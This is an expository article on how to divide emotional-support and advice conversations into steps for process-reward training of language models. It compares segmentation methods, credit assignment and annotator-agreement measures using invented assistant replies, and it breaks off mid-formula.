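# What counts as a step when supervising value-laden conversations

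## Steps, rewards and conversations that nothing can check

Step-level supervision trains a language model by scoring each part of an output separately, whereas the more usual training gives the whole output one score. Researchers developed it mostly on mathematics problems, where a part is typically a line of working that is either right or wrong. Some now apply it to emotional support. Emotional support, personal advice and refusals are all value-laden conversations, whose quality depends on contestable judgements about what is good, kind, safe or respectful. These conversations contain no lines of working, so anyone supervising them in steps has to decide what a step is.

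### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing what to say next, and adjusts it so that choices followed by a high reward become more likely.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe in three stages. Developers first train a model on examples of instructions and good answers. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and they use these to train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. The reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and training fits the numbers to the relation

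$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

where the left side is the probability that a person prefers the first reply. A lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73 per cent, and adding ten points to every score would change nothing. In the third stage the policy writes replies to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters accordingly, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

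The core of that last stage is a short formula:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy $\pi$, $s$ for the text so far and $a$ for an action. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and $\Psi$ measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula doesn't specify how much text counts as one action, or how much of the output shares one value of $\Psi$.

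In the usual setup, an episode is one prompt and one reply, and the whole reply gets a single score, even if it is three hundred tokens long. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of the reply contributed to the result. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does almost none of this. The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and GRPO gives every token in a reply the same credit, based on the difference between that reply's score and the group's average. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. It works badly over many turns. If an AI agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct ones afterwards, all of them receive the same penalty. The same problem arises in a long support conversation,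 where one dismissive reply near the start can lower the final score and so count against every good reply that followed.

### One score or many

An outcome reward is one score for the whole output, and a process reward consists of separate scores for its steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both for reasoning tasks, and in simplified notation the definitions are:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} \in \{0,1\}, \qquad R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

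A verifier is a procedure that settles whether an output is correct, such as comparing it with an answer key or running a proof checker. Some papers also call reward models verifiers, but a reward model predicts somebody's judgement and doesn't settle whether the output is correct. The outcome reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The process reward is the sum of the scores of the $n$ intermediate steps, where $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ given the prompt and the steps before it. Adding is only one way to combine step scores, and it has side effects.

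An outcome reward does not need a verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "outcome reward model" for any model that scores a complete response, whether for correctness or human preference. The standard recipe's reward model is an outcome reward model by that definition.

A process reward model scores each step. In the usual training, as Lambert describes it, each step ends with a label of correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), and the training loss is computed only on those labels. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for local correctness from labels for value, which estimate how much a step contributes to reaching the right final answer. Math-Shepherd produces value labels without human help. It has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and marks the step as correct if enough of the endings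 reach the right answer, so it needs an answer key to check them against.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, give the formal definition. Let $\Sigma^*$ be the set of all strings of tokens. A process reward model is a function

$$f_\phi:\Sigma^*\to(\Sigma^*\times\mathbb{R})^*, \qquad f_\phi(y)=\big((y_{:k_1},r_0),\,(y_{k_1:k_2},r_1),\,\dots,\,(y_{k_n:},r_n)\big)$$

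with parameters $\phi$. It takes an output $y$, cuts it at positions $k_1$ to $k_n$, and returns each stretch together with a number. The stretches cover the output from beginning to end without overlap. An outcome reward model is the trivial case with no cuts, $f(y)=((y,r))$.

Under this definition, the way a conversation is cut into steps is part of the reward model. If two teams use the same judge and the same instructions, but one cuts at sentences and the other at turns, they have built different reward models. The definition also allows for cuts that nobody chose. Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with a single outcome score per reply has exactly the same training objective as a version with step rewards, in which the steps are set by the openings that several sampled replies share. In their toy example, three outputs begin with the tokens JKL, and two of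 those continue with NQ before they diverge. One of the two, JKLNQST, therefore has three steps: JKL, whose reward is the average score of the three outputs; NQ, whose reward is the average of the two; and ST, whose reward is the output's own score. They measured how often outputs overlap in practice on mathematical reasoning, and supportive replies to the same message could overlap much more or much less.

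### Why mathematics has steps

A line of written mathematics usually makes one claim that follows, or fails to follow, from the lines above. Developers can also train a model to number its steps. *PDCR* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, says the most common rule is to start a new step at each line break or after sentence-ending punctuation. The rule is arbitrary, but it does little harm where someone can still test the text between breaks. Human labellers judged the solutions in PRM800K, the dataset behind much of this work, line by line, and continuation methods such as Math-Shepherd work with breaks almost anywhere.

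This is only a working convention. *TRACES* (2026), which tags reasoning steps to stop a model early, lists four families of segmentation method in the literature and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, go further and conclude that the field has no principled method for deciding where a logical thought begins or ends. They find mathematics comparatively easy to split into steps because a new line often coincides with logical progress. They find computer code harder because its parts nest inside one another, so scoring every line adds noise and breaks up the syntax, while scoring whole functions loses most of the detail that step-level scores exist to provide. A process reward model may then penalise valid work only because it was split at an awkward place.

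A checkable final answer does not guarantee useful scores for individual steps. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports dividing reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks and explicit tags, and scoring them with a language model judge, rules that matched intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods gave a meaningful learning signal at any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Plausible signals, where they existed, differed substantially between linear algebra and logical inference. The failure was too broad to single out the step boundaries as the cause, but it suggests that step scores may also fail in conversations, where even the final answer can't be checked.

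### When no answer key exists

Lambert illustrates the difference with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models. The question of which poem is better has no right answer, unlike the question of who the president of the United States is. Value-laden conversations also lack a right answer, and they have consequences for a real person.

Suppose a woman writes that her brother has asked her for money for the third time this year and that she feels guilty for wanting to say no. The assistant's reply has four sentences: a remark that this sounds wearing, an assurance that she is free to refuse, a claim that her brother will never change until somebody lets him fail, and a suggestion of a written agreement if she does lend him money. No procedure can determine whether this reply is good. We could complete it a hundred times from the second sentence, but we couldn't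 count the correct endings because there are none. We can use a judge's opinion instead, but any doubts about that opinion then apply to every step label based on it.

Some of the reply's quality does not belong to any single stretch of text. The assurance that she may refuse reads as support after the sympathetic remark, but would read as curt without it. The reply also never asks why the brother needs the money, which a careful adviser might consider its worst fault. Sullivan and Koller's definition attaches every number to existing text, so a judge who wants to penalise the missing question must either mark down a sentence that is fine in itself or lower the score of the whole reply.

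Competent people will also disagree about it. One counsellor may think the assurance was what the woman most needed to hear, and another may think the assistant had no right to give it. Lambert adds that even one person's judgements may be unstable, because preferences drift over time and the way an interface displays the options influences the choice between them. A disagreement between two labellers may therefore not mean that one of them has made a mistake, as it normally would in mathematics.

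Researchers who train models for emotional support therefore build scores out of criteria. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) rates each supporter turn on emotional attunement, usefulness of the information, conversational realism and fit with the chosen support strategy, and uses a weighted total as the reward. The weights are a value judgement too. *MICA* (2026) represents the user's emotional state as a point and measures its distance from an origin that stands for the state the assistant should bring about. It rewards the change in distance after each reply, because the distance itself mostly reflects earlier turns. For example, a good reply might bring a very distressed user from 9 to 7, while a clumsy one lets a nearly settled user slip from 2 to 3. If the reward were the distance itself, the clumsy reply would score better. Researchers still have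 to judge whether the distance measures what matters to the user.

Criteria also change with the size of the step being judged. *CounselTraj* (2026), a study of simulated counselling, evaluates single counsellor replies on eight counselling skills, such as active listening. It evaluates whole sessions on different criteria, including the therapeutic alliance between counsellor and client and the session's coherence and progress. Listening can be judged from one reply alone, but progress hardly can. Some qualities of a larger step in this kind of conversation cannot be judged from a smaller one, and adding up the smaller steps' scores will not necessarily measure them.

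Other kinds of tasks also lack checks on intermediate steps. Zhang examined 42 methods in full and found that 32 explicitly respond to what the survey calls weak local verifiability, meaning that nobody can directly confirm whether an intermediate step was correct. Many of the tasks in that literature, such as repairing software, still end in a pass or a fail. Zhang suggests calibrating a judge of steps against what happens when the task continues from that point, but in a value-laden conversation the continuation needs a judge as well.

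### Three roles and a ladder of sizes

The word "step" can refer to three different units, and papers often differ in which one they mean. The unit of judgement is the stretch of text that a judge labels, the unit of reward is the stretch that carries a reward, and the unit of action is the stretch that the learning algorithm treats as one choice. In *PDCR* a step is the unit of reward. In *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) it is the unit of action, and each action writes one segment of reasoning. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the final answer, so the algorithm has to estimate the value of each segment.

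A mismatch between the roles can cause problems, and so can fixing it. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses an algorithm that treats the whole response as one action to match a reward for the whole response, although the model still writes token by token. Such algorithms use the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to limit how far the policy may move in one update. When the action is the whole response, a ratio outside the permitted range blocks learning from every token in the response, including tokens whose own probabilities barely changed.

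Each of the three units can vary in size. Zhang's survey uses four sizes, from largest to smallest: episode, turn, segment and token. Work on conversation needs a few more.

| Size | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Everything both speakers say, from the first message to the last |
| Run of turns | Several consecutive turns, short of the whole conversation |
| Turn | Everything one speaker says before the other speaks; for an assistant, one whole reply |
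| Sentence | One sentence of a reply |
| Clause | A part of a sentence that makes one statement or performs one act |
| Entropy segment | A short stretch of tokens that ends where the model becomes uncertain about the next token |
| Token | A word or a fragment of a word |

The rungs do not nest perfectly, since an entropy segment can cross a clause boundary. Whether a reward counts as "outcome" or "process" also depends on the length of the episode. A score for one reply is an outcome reward if the episode ends with that reply, but a process reward if the reply is one of twenty in a session.

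In the reply about the brother, the unit of judgement is the sentence, the unit of reward is the turn and the unit of action is the token. A judge labels the reply's four sentences +1 for the sympathy, +1 for the assurance, −1 for the claim that he will never change, and 0 for the written agreement. The developers add these up and give the reply a reward of 1. Other sampled replies to the same message average 0, so GRPO raises the probability of every token in this one. This makes the policy more likely to tell the woman that her brother will never change.

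## Ways of cutting a conversation into units

Someone chose to cut the reply about the brother into sentences before the judge labelled it. A different choice would have given the judge different pieces of text to label. Some ways of cutting need only a few lines of code, while others need a trained annotator or a second language model. The pieces may be meant for a person to read and judge, or only to suit a learning algorithm.

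An invented exchange makes them easier to compare. A woman writes that her mother has early dementia and still drives. She asks whether to hide the car keys, and how to get into her mother's email to cancel the insurance. The assistant replies:

> This is hard to face. Hiding the keys may keep her safe, but it also takes a decision away from her. I can't help you get into her email without her permission, but the insurer can tell you what authority you need. You could hide the keys tonight and speak to her doctor later.

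This reply is one turn of four sentences and seven clauses. It contains a refusal next to an offer of an alternative. Separating the two would let a judge score each on its merits, but would also make the refusal look as if it came with no alternative. The suggestion to hide the keys comes in the last sentence, two sentences after the assistant admits what the mother would lose if they were hidden.

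### Changes of speaker

The simplest method is to start a new unit whenever the speaker changes. Chat software already records who wrote each message, so the rule needs no interpretation. The main error to avoid is counting every message as a turn. If a user sends three short messages before the assistant answers, they make up one turn, but a program that counts messages will record three.

Spoken conversation is harder to divide into units. *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2* (Bunt, 2019) gives an example in which one person asks another where in Colorado he has skied. He names four resorts over four turns because the questioner keeps interjecting with remarks such as "Really?" and "Uh-huh". Cutting at every change of speaker splits his answer into four incomplete pieces.

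Cutting at each change of speaker leaves the reply about the keys as a single unit, so one score has to cover its sympathy, refusal and advice.

### Sentence splitters and punctuation

A sentence splitter divides text into sentences. The simplest kind cuts at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead used spaCy, a software library for analysing language, to split answers to factual questions. Either method should find the four sentences of the reply about the keys. If the reply ended with "speak to Dr. Shah later", the simple rule would wrongly cut after "Dr." If the assistant wrote its suggestions as bullet points without full stops, a rule that ignored line breaks would return the whole list as one sentence.

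Units of this size keep the refusal together with the alternative, and the benefit of hiding the keys together with its cost. The suggestion to hide them tonight falls in a separate unit that doesn't mention the cost.

Wu and colleagues also needed smaller pieces, so they split each sentence again at commas and semicolons and called the results sub-sentences. Applied to the running reply, their rule gives exactly its seven clauses:

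> This is hard to face. | Hiding the keys may keep her safe, | but it also takes a decision away from her. | I can't help you get into her email without her permission, | but the insurer can tell you what authority you need. | You could hide the keys tonight | and speak to her doctor later.

The neat result depends on the punctuation. Without the comma after "permission", the refusal and the other route would form one piece. If the last sentence advised her to "speak to her doctor, her sister, and the insurer", the rule would make "her sister" a separate piece, although it contains no statement a judge could assess.

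Papers can use the same name for different units. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several sizes of unit, including one it calls the sentence. Its splitter cuts at full stops, exclamation marks, question marks and line breaks, but also at commas, colons and semicolons. It divides the running reply into the same seven pieces as the sub-sentence rule of Wu and colleagues. "Sentence-level" results from the two papers therefore refer to different units, and Yin and colleagues' sentence results are better evidence about clauses.

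### Elementary discourse units

Linguists worked on this problem long before anyone trained a language model with rewards. Rhetorical Structure Theory describes a text as a tree in which relations such as cause, contrast and condition link small stretches into larger ones. The smallest are called elementary discourse units. Carlson and Marcu, in *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual*, wrote rules for finding them in 385 *Wall Street Journal* articles. They list rival proposals for the basic unit, including the sentence, the turn of talk and the prosodic unit, which is defined by the rhythm and intonation of speech. They chose the clause as a compromise between fine detail and units that annotators could identify consistently.

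An annotator following their rules asks what grammatical job each clause does. A clause that serves as the subject or object of a verb stays where it is, so "hiding the keys" is not a unit. An infinitive that completes a verb also stays, which keeps "help you get into her email" together. Clauses that report what somebody says, thinks or knows are an exception, so "what authority you need" splits off from "the insurer can tell you". Some phrases without a verb become units too if they open with a strong signal such as "because of", "despite" or "without". Commas and full stops never justify a cut by themselves. By these rules the reply has nine units:

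> This is a hard thing to face. | Hiding the keys may keep her safe, | but it also takes a decision away from her. | I can't help you get into her email | without her permission, | but the insurer can tell you | what authority you need. | You could hide the keys tonight, | and speak to her doctor later.

"To face" might make a tenth, because the manual also cuts off infinitives that modify a noun.

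The two extra cuts are awkward for a judge of values. They turn "I can't help you get into her email" into a flat refusal and make its condition a separate unit, which no judge could call right or wrong by itself. The result also depends on small differences in wording. If the assistant had written "I can help you get into her email only with her permission", the condition would have stayed attached, because Carlson and Marcu exclude phrases that open with "with" on the grounds that the word is too ambiguous a signal.

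Carlson and Marcu knew that wording affects the number of units. They give four versions of a sentence about a company's profits, all with essentially the same meaning. Three split into two units, while the fourth is a single clause and counts as one. The assistant could likewise have written "Hiding the keys would trade some of her independence for safety", which puts the benefit and the cost into one unit. Carlson and Marcu accepted losing such distinctions to keep annotation consistent, which was reasonable for a corpus of news, but a developer who wants to know whether a refusal was considerate has less reason to accept this.

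Another segmenter, distributed by Simon Fraser University, treats only independent clauses and adjunct clauses as units. Adjunct clauses modify another clause without being required by its verb. The segmenter therefore keeps "what authority you need" with "tell you", and it keeps "without her permission" with the refusal because that phrase is not a clause.

### Dialogue acts

A dialogue act is something a speaker does by speaking, such as asking, promising or declining. Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues (2015) define it as communicative activity with a communicative function and a semantic content. The content is what the act is about, and the function is how the act changes what the listener knows or believes once they have understood it. In older annotation schemes, annotators first cut a dialogue into grammatical units and then labelled each one. Under the international standard ISO 24617-2,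 they look for communicative functions and mark the minimal stretch of communicative behaviour that has each function, which Bunt calls a functional segment.

A segment is minimal if it leaves out anything that doesn't contribute to the act. A traveller in one of Bunt's examples asks what time "the train to ehm,... Viareggio" leaves. The words on either side of the "ehm" form one segment, the request, and the "ehm" is a separate segment whose function is to gain time.

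In the running example, an annotator would probably label the opening of the reply as an Inform, the standard's general label for giving information, and might attach a sentiment to it. The refusal is a conditional Decline Request, because the standard treats a condition such as "without her permission" as a qualifier on the act rather than a separate segment. Both clauses of the last sentence are Suggestions. The clause about the insurer is harder to label because it is worded as an Inform but may be meant to suggest that the woman ring the insurer. Bunt tells annotators to ask what the speaker was trying to achieve, which favours Suggestion. A judge would probably rate a reply that redirects her above one that only mentions a fact.

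The woman's question about the keys raises another difficulty because the reply answers it in two places. The second sentence gives the benefit and the drawback, and the fourth suggests hiding the keys tonight. As in the Colorado example, these three clauses could form one Answer that leaves out the refusal between them. This segment would improve on the earlier cuts by keeping the recommendation together with its qualification. But Sullivan and Koller's definition of a process reward model requires continuous pieces, so developers would have to extend the definition or fill the gap.

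This procedure is also the most demanding for annotators, who have to infer an intention before they can place a boundary. Bunt allows them to read ahead in the dialogue when accuracy matters most, so the user's next message may help them decide where to divide the assistant's last one. A trainer who scores replies as soon as the model writes them does not have that message.

### Cuts from the model's own probabilities

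Two further procedures ignore grammar and purpose. They need a language model's probabilities for each token, and a program then places the boundaries.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At position $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\,\ln p_i(v)$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Yin and colleagues start a new segment at token $i$ when $H_i$ exceeds 1.75. They assume that a model can predict the words inside a complete phrase fairly well, and is less certain at the start of a new one. Suppose the model has read as far as "but it also takes". If it splits its probability evenly among four next tokens, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the segment continues. If it splits it among eight, the entropy is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ and a new segment begins. The second sentence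 might then come out like this, with cuts invented for illustration:

> Hiding the keys may | keep her safe, but it also takes | a decision away from her.

The middle piece contains the benefit and the beginning of the drawback, so a person could hardly say whether it was respectful. Yin and colleagues don't ask people to judge segments, because they think pieces of dialogue lack clear criteria for human evaluation and whole responses are easier to compare. They train their reward model on preferences between whole responses, and from these it learns to score the segments. An entropy segment can therefore serve as a unit of reward even if people would struggle to judge it on its own.

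For cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25, the paper reports average entropy segment lengths of 10 to 22 tokens and equates them with about three to seven words. These ranges are hard to reconcile, since an English word usually takes only slightly more than one token. The running reply has 56 words, or 63 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. It would have between 8 and 19 segments at three to seven words each, but only about three to six at 10 to 22 tokens each. Segments of the longer length would be roughly the size of clauses and sentences, so entropy segments may not always be shorter than clauses.

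The boundaries also depend on the model used to find them. Yin and colleagues use the fine-tuned model from which training starts, even to divide replies the policy produces later. A different starting model could divide the same reply differently. A stock refusal that the model has seen thousands of times might remain a single segment, while a more unusual and thoughtful refusal might be split into several.

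In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to place boundaries where the expected result of the output changes. Measuring that change at every token would take too much computation, so they use tokens to which the policy gave a probability below a set threshold. They expect the result to change at these tokens because the solution could have gone another way there. They place the boundaries so that every segment contains the same number of these tokens, five in their main experiment.

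This rule and the entropy rule can give different results even when the same model supplies the probabilities. Suppose the policy has written "Hiding the" and gives "keys" a probability of 0.95 and "car" a probability of 0.01, but writes "car". The entropy is low because "keys" has nearly all the probability, so the entropy rule makes no cut. The rule of Guo and colleagues marks "car" because that word was unlikely.

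The values come only after the cut, from continuations like those in Math-Shepherd, nine at each boundary in the main experiment. The share that reach the right answer estimates the value $V$ at that point, and the credit for segment $k$ is the change across it:

$$A_k = V(\text{end of segment } k) - V(\text{start of segment } k)$$

If three of nine continuations succeed from the start of a segment and six of nine from its end, the segment's score is $6/9 - 3/9 = 1/3$. Guo and colleagues tested this on mathematics. For the reply about the keys, a program could place the same kind of boundaries using only the probabilities, but a judge would have to supply the values.

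For long solutions, Guo and colleagues use a simpler rule and cut after a fixed number of tokens. They say that segments need not be semantically complete. In one setup, the first two segments have 30 tokens each and the third has the rest. If each word and punctuation mark again counts as one token, the first segment of the running reply ends with "I can't help you" and the second begins with "get into her email". The third is "doctor later." Such cuts may be harmless when a program computes the credit from finished solutions, but a judge who read only the first segment would think the assistant had refused to help at all.

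### Marker words and AI judges

Another language model can choose the boundaries. The developer gives it the reply and an instruction, such as to divide the text wherever the assistant starts doing something new, and it returns a list of pieces. This is the most flexible procedure, because the model could keep a refusal with its condition and avoid splitting a list at a comma. The instruction could also tell it to keep every recommendation with its qualification.

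The flexibility makes the procedure harder to control. The judge may paraphrase a piece or drop a few words, so a program has to check that the pieces add up to the original reply. A second run may cut the same reply differently. If the judge cuts and scores in one pass, its opinion can also influence where it cuts. A judge that dislikes the refusal might isolate it and give it a low score, while one that approves might keep it with the offer of another route and score the two together highly.

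People who mark text freely also cut and judge it at the same time. Wu and colleagues asked workers to highlight any stretch that contained an error and to name the type of error, which left the rest of the answer uncut. The researchers then trained their reward models on fixed units instead, using sub-sentences for irrelevance and repetition and whole sentences for factual errors. One answer can thus be divided in several ways, each suited to a different type of error.

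Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, use marker words such as "however", "so", "but" and "wait" to divide mathematical reasoning into steps. They considered using another model to find the steps, but thought it would add uncertainty. Instead, a program finds the marker words, ignores any that come too soon after the last cut, and moves each boundary back to the start of the sentence so that no step begins mid-sentence. It also skips the opening of the text, where the model usually restates the problem.

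The word "but" occurs twice in the running reply, in the second and third sentences. If neither falls in the skipped opening or too close to another cut, the program returns three pieces: the sympathy, the sentence that weighs up hiding the keys, and everything from the refusal to the end. Moving a cut to the start of its sentence changes nothing when the sentence begins "But wait". It matters here because the "but" before "the insurer" marks the change from refusing to helping, and the program moves that cut to the start of the refusal, which leaves the refusal and the help in one piece.

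| Procedure | Refusal and other route | Benefit and cost of hiding the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Change of speaker | Joined | Joined |
| Sentence | Joined | Joined, but the later suggestion is separate |
| Commas and semicolons | Separate | Separate |
| Elementary discourse units, by the rules of Carlson and Marcu | Separate, and the refusal loses its condition | Separate |
| Functional segments | Separate | Separate, or joined with the later suggestion in one answer |
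| Entropy above 1.75 | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Equal numbers of unlikely tokens | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy |
| Marker words | Joined, along with the final suggestions | Joined |
| AI judge | Depends on the instruction and the run | Depends on the instruction and the run |

### Omissions, tone and emphasis

Some faults are omissions, so no way of dividing the text into units can isolate them. The reply about the brother, for example, is missing a question. The reply about the keys does not suggest talking to the mother herself, or warn that cancelling the insurance would not stop her driving and could leave her driving uninsured.

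Wu and colleagues faced this problem in question answering. They let workers mark missing information only on the answer as a whole, but also asked them to mark the sentences in the reference passages that contained it. This locates an omission in the passages rather than in the answer. Personal advice usually has no reference passage. Every reply leaves out many things, and somebody has to decide which of them a good adviser would have included. Even a whole turn may be too small a unit for that decision, because the assistant might have meant to ask about the mother's wishes in its next reply.

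Particular words convey the tone, but they are scattered. The opening sentence makes the later refusal sound less cold, and the hedges "may" and "could" leave the choice to the daughter. ISO 24617-2 treats sentiment and certainty as properties of an act, not as units. An annotator can attach either to a segment, but the standard has no fixed list of sentiments and Bunt gives no guidelines for choosing one. Even certainty takes some interpretation. Bunt points out that in "I'll probably come around eight o'clock" the doubt is about the time, not the promise to come. Similarly, the "may" in "may keep her safe" could mean that the assistant is unsure, or that hiding keys works for some drivers and not for others.

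Emphasis depends on how units relate to one another. In Rhetorical Structure Theory, some relations link two equally important units, and others link a nucleus, which carries the main point, to a satellite that supports it. Carlson and Marcu suggest telling them apart by deletion, since a passage still works without its satellite, though perhaps less well, but becomes much less coherent without its nucleus. The reply gives safety and the mother's decision equal weight. It could have read "Although it takes a decision away from her, hiding the keys may keep her safe", which makes the same two claims but turns the loss of her decision into a satellite. A judge who scored each claim separately would give both versions the same marks, even though the second favours hiding the keys more strongly.

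Showing the judge more of the reply helps with some of this. Wu and colleagues' reward models score each piece of an answer with the whole answer as input. Yin and colleagues' reward model scores each segment using only the prompt and the text up to that point. It would score "Hiding the keys may keep her safe" before the downside appears, but its score for "You could hide the keys tonight" could reflect that downside.

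A judge who sees the whole reply still has to assign the score to a particular piece of it. Suppose the judge objects that the assistant recognises the mother's right to decide and then suggests overriding it that same night. Each clause may be acceptable alone, and the fault is in combining them. The refusal comes between the two clauses, so any continuous piece that contains both also contains the refusal. The judge can lower the score of that larger piece or of just one of the two clauses.

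## Measuring agreement on boundaries and on labels

Boundary agreement measures whether annotators cut a text in the same places, and label agreement measures whether they give the same label to a piece that is already cut. Suppose two annotators read the reply about the keys, and both object that it suggests overriding the mother that same night. If one highlights "You could hide the keys tonight" and the other only "hide the keys tonight", they agree about the fault but not about where it begins. Another pair might highlight the same six words but label the suggestion differently, one as disrespectful and the other as sensible.

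When a program splits the text, every annotator receives the same pieces, so developers can measure agreement only on labels. They can then report high agreement without learning whether anyone would have split the text that way. Annotators who highlight freely can disagree about both where a piece starts and ends and how to label it.

### Labels on fixed pieces

Percentage agreement is the share of pieces to which two annotators give the same label. It overstates their agreement when one label is common. If each annotator calls 90 of 100 clauses acceptable but picks them at random, they will still agree on about 82, because $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

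Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of pieces to which the first and second annotators give label $c$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If the two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 clauses, kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or 0.44. If each had called only half the clauses acceptable, the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.80.

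Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators and estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels. Randolph's kappa assumes that annotators who guess use every label equally often, so $P_e$ is one half for two labels and one third for three. Randolph's kappa would be 0.80 for the 90 matches in both cases, however unevenly the annotators used the labels.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement, and lets some disagreements count for more than others:

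$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},\qquad D_o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,k} o_{ck}\,\delta(c,k),\qquad D_e=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c,k} n_c\,n_k\,\delta(c,k)$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two annotators, $n$ is the total number of labels they gave, $n_c$ is the number of times they used label $c$, and $o_{ck}$ is the number of times one annotator gave a piece label $c$ and the other gave it label $k$, counting each pair in both orders. The distance $\delta$ is 0 for identical labels. For plain categories it is 1 for any mismatch, and for numerical scores it is the squared difference, so a disagreement between +1 and −1 counts four times as much as one between +1 and 0. On the 100 clauses with 90 acceptable, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels.

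By convention, 0.667 is the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found that agreement among people scoring translations fell below this threshold for nearly all language pairs and types of text. They suggest the threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task, and the same doubt would apply to judgements of kindness or respect.

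### Boundaries that nearly match

Kappa and alpha compare labels on a shared list of pieces, but people who highlight text freely don't produce a shared list. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) rejects Cohen's kappa for highlighted text for this reason. A researcher can still create a list by treating every gap between words as a piece and labeling it "cut" or "no cut". *MockConf* (2025), a dataset of student interpreting, uses this kind of kappa for boundaries and a separate kappa for labels.

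This method treats a near miss as a complete miss. If two annotators each make ten cuts in a 101-word reply, which has 100 gaps between words, and nine of their cuts match, they disagree at two gaps. $P_o$ is then 0.98, $P_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.89. Kappa would be the same whether the two unmatched cuts were one word apart or fifty.

Annotators often differ in how much they highlight. One annotator in *MockConf* marked spans nearly twice as long as the others'. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), a dataset of problems in academic writing, annotators sometimes identified the same problem but highlighted more or less of the text around it. In other cases, one annotator highlighted nothing.

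Overlap measures are more forgiving. They take one annotator's highlights as the reference. Precision $P$ is the share of the other annotator's highlighting that matches the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the other annotator found, and the F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The result depends on what counts as a match. For the two highlights of the suggestion to hide the keys, exact matching gives 0 because the starting points differ. Relaxed matching gives 1 because it accepts any overlap. Partial credit by length gives 0.8 because the shorter highlight lies entirely inside the longer one but covers only four of its six words. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, allows each boundary to differ by up to four characters, which is too few to cover the missing "You could".

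The choice between exact and relaxed matching can decide whether annotators appear to agree at all. *CuRIAM* (2023), a dataset of how US Supreme Court opinions discuss language and interpretation, reports an F1 of 0.090 for one annotator's direct quotations under exact matching and 0.881 under relaxed matching. But relaxed matching can reward carelessness, because an annotator who highlights a whole reply overlaps with every fault that anyone else finds. F1 also doesn't correct for chance agreement, and it gives no credit for adjacent highlights that don't overlap.

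Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced a measure called gamma in 2015 that handles these cases. A program pairs up the annotators' spans in whatever way produces the least total disorder, and it may leave a span unpaired at a fixed cost. It then compares the result with the disorder expected from randomly placed annotations:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\text{observed disorder}}{\text{expected disorder}}$$

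The positional disorder between spans $u$ and $v$, as a multiple of the cost of leaving one span unpaired, is

$$d(u,v)=\left(\frac{|s_u-s_v|+|e_u-e_v|}{\ell_u+\ell_v}\right)^2$$

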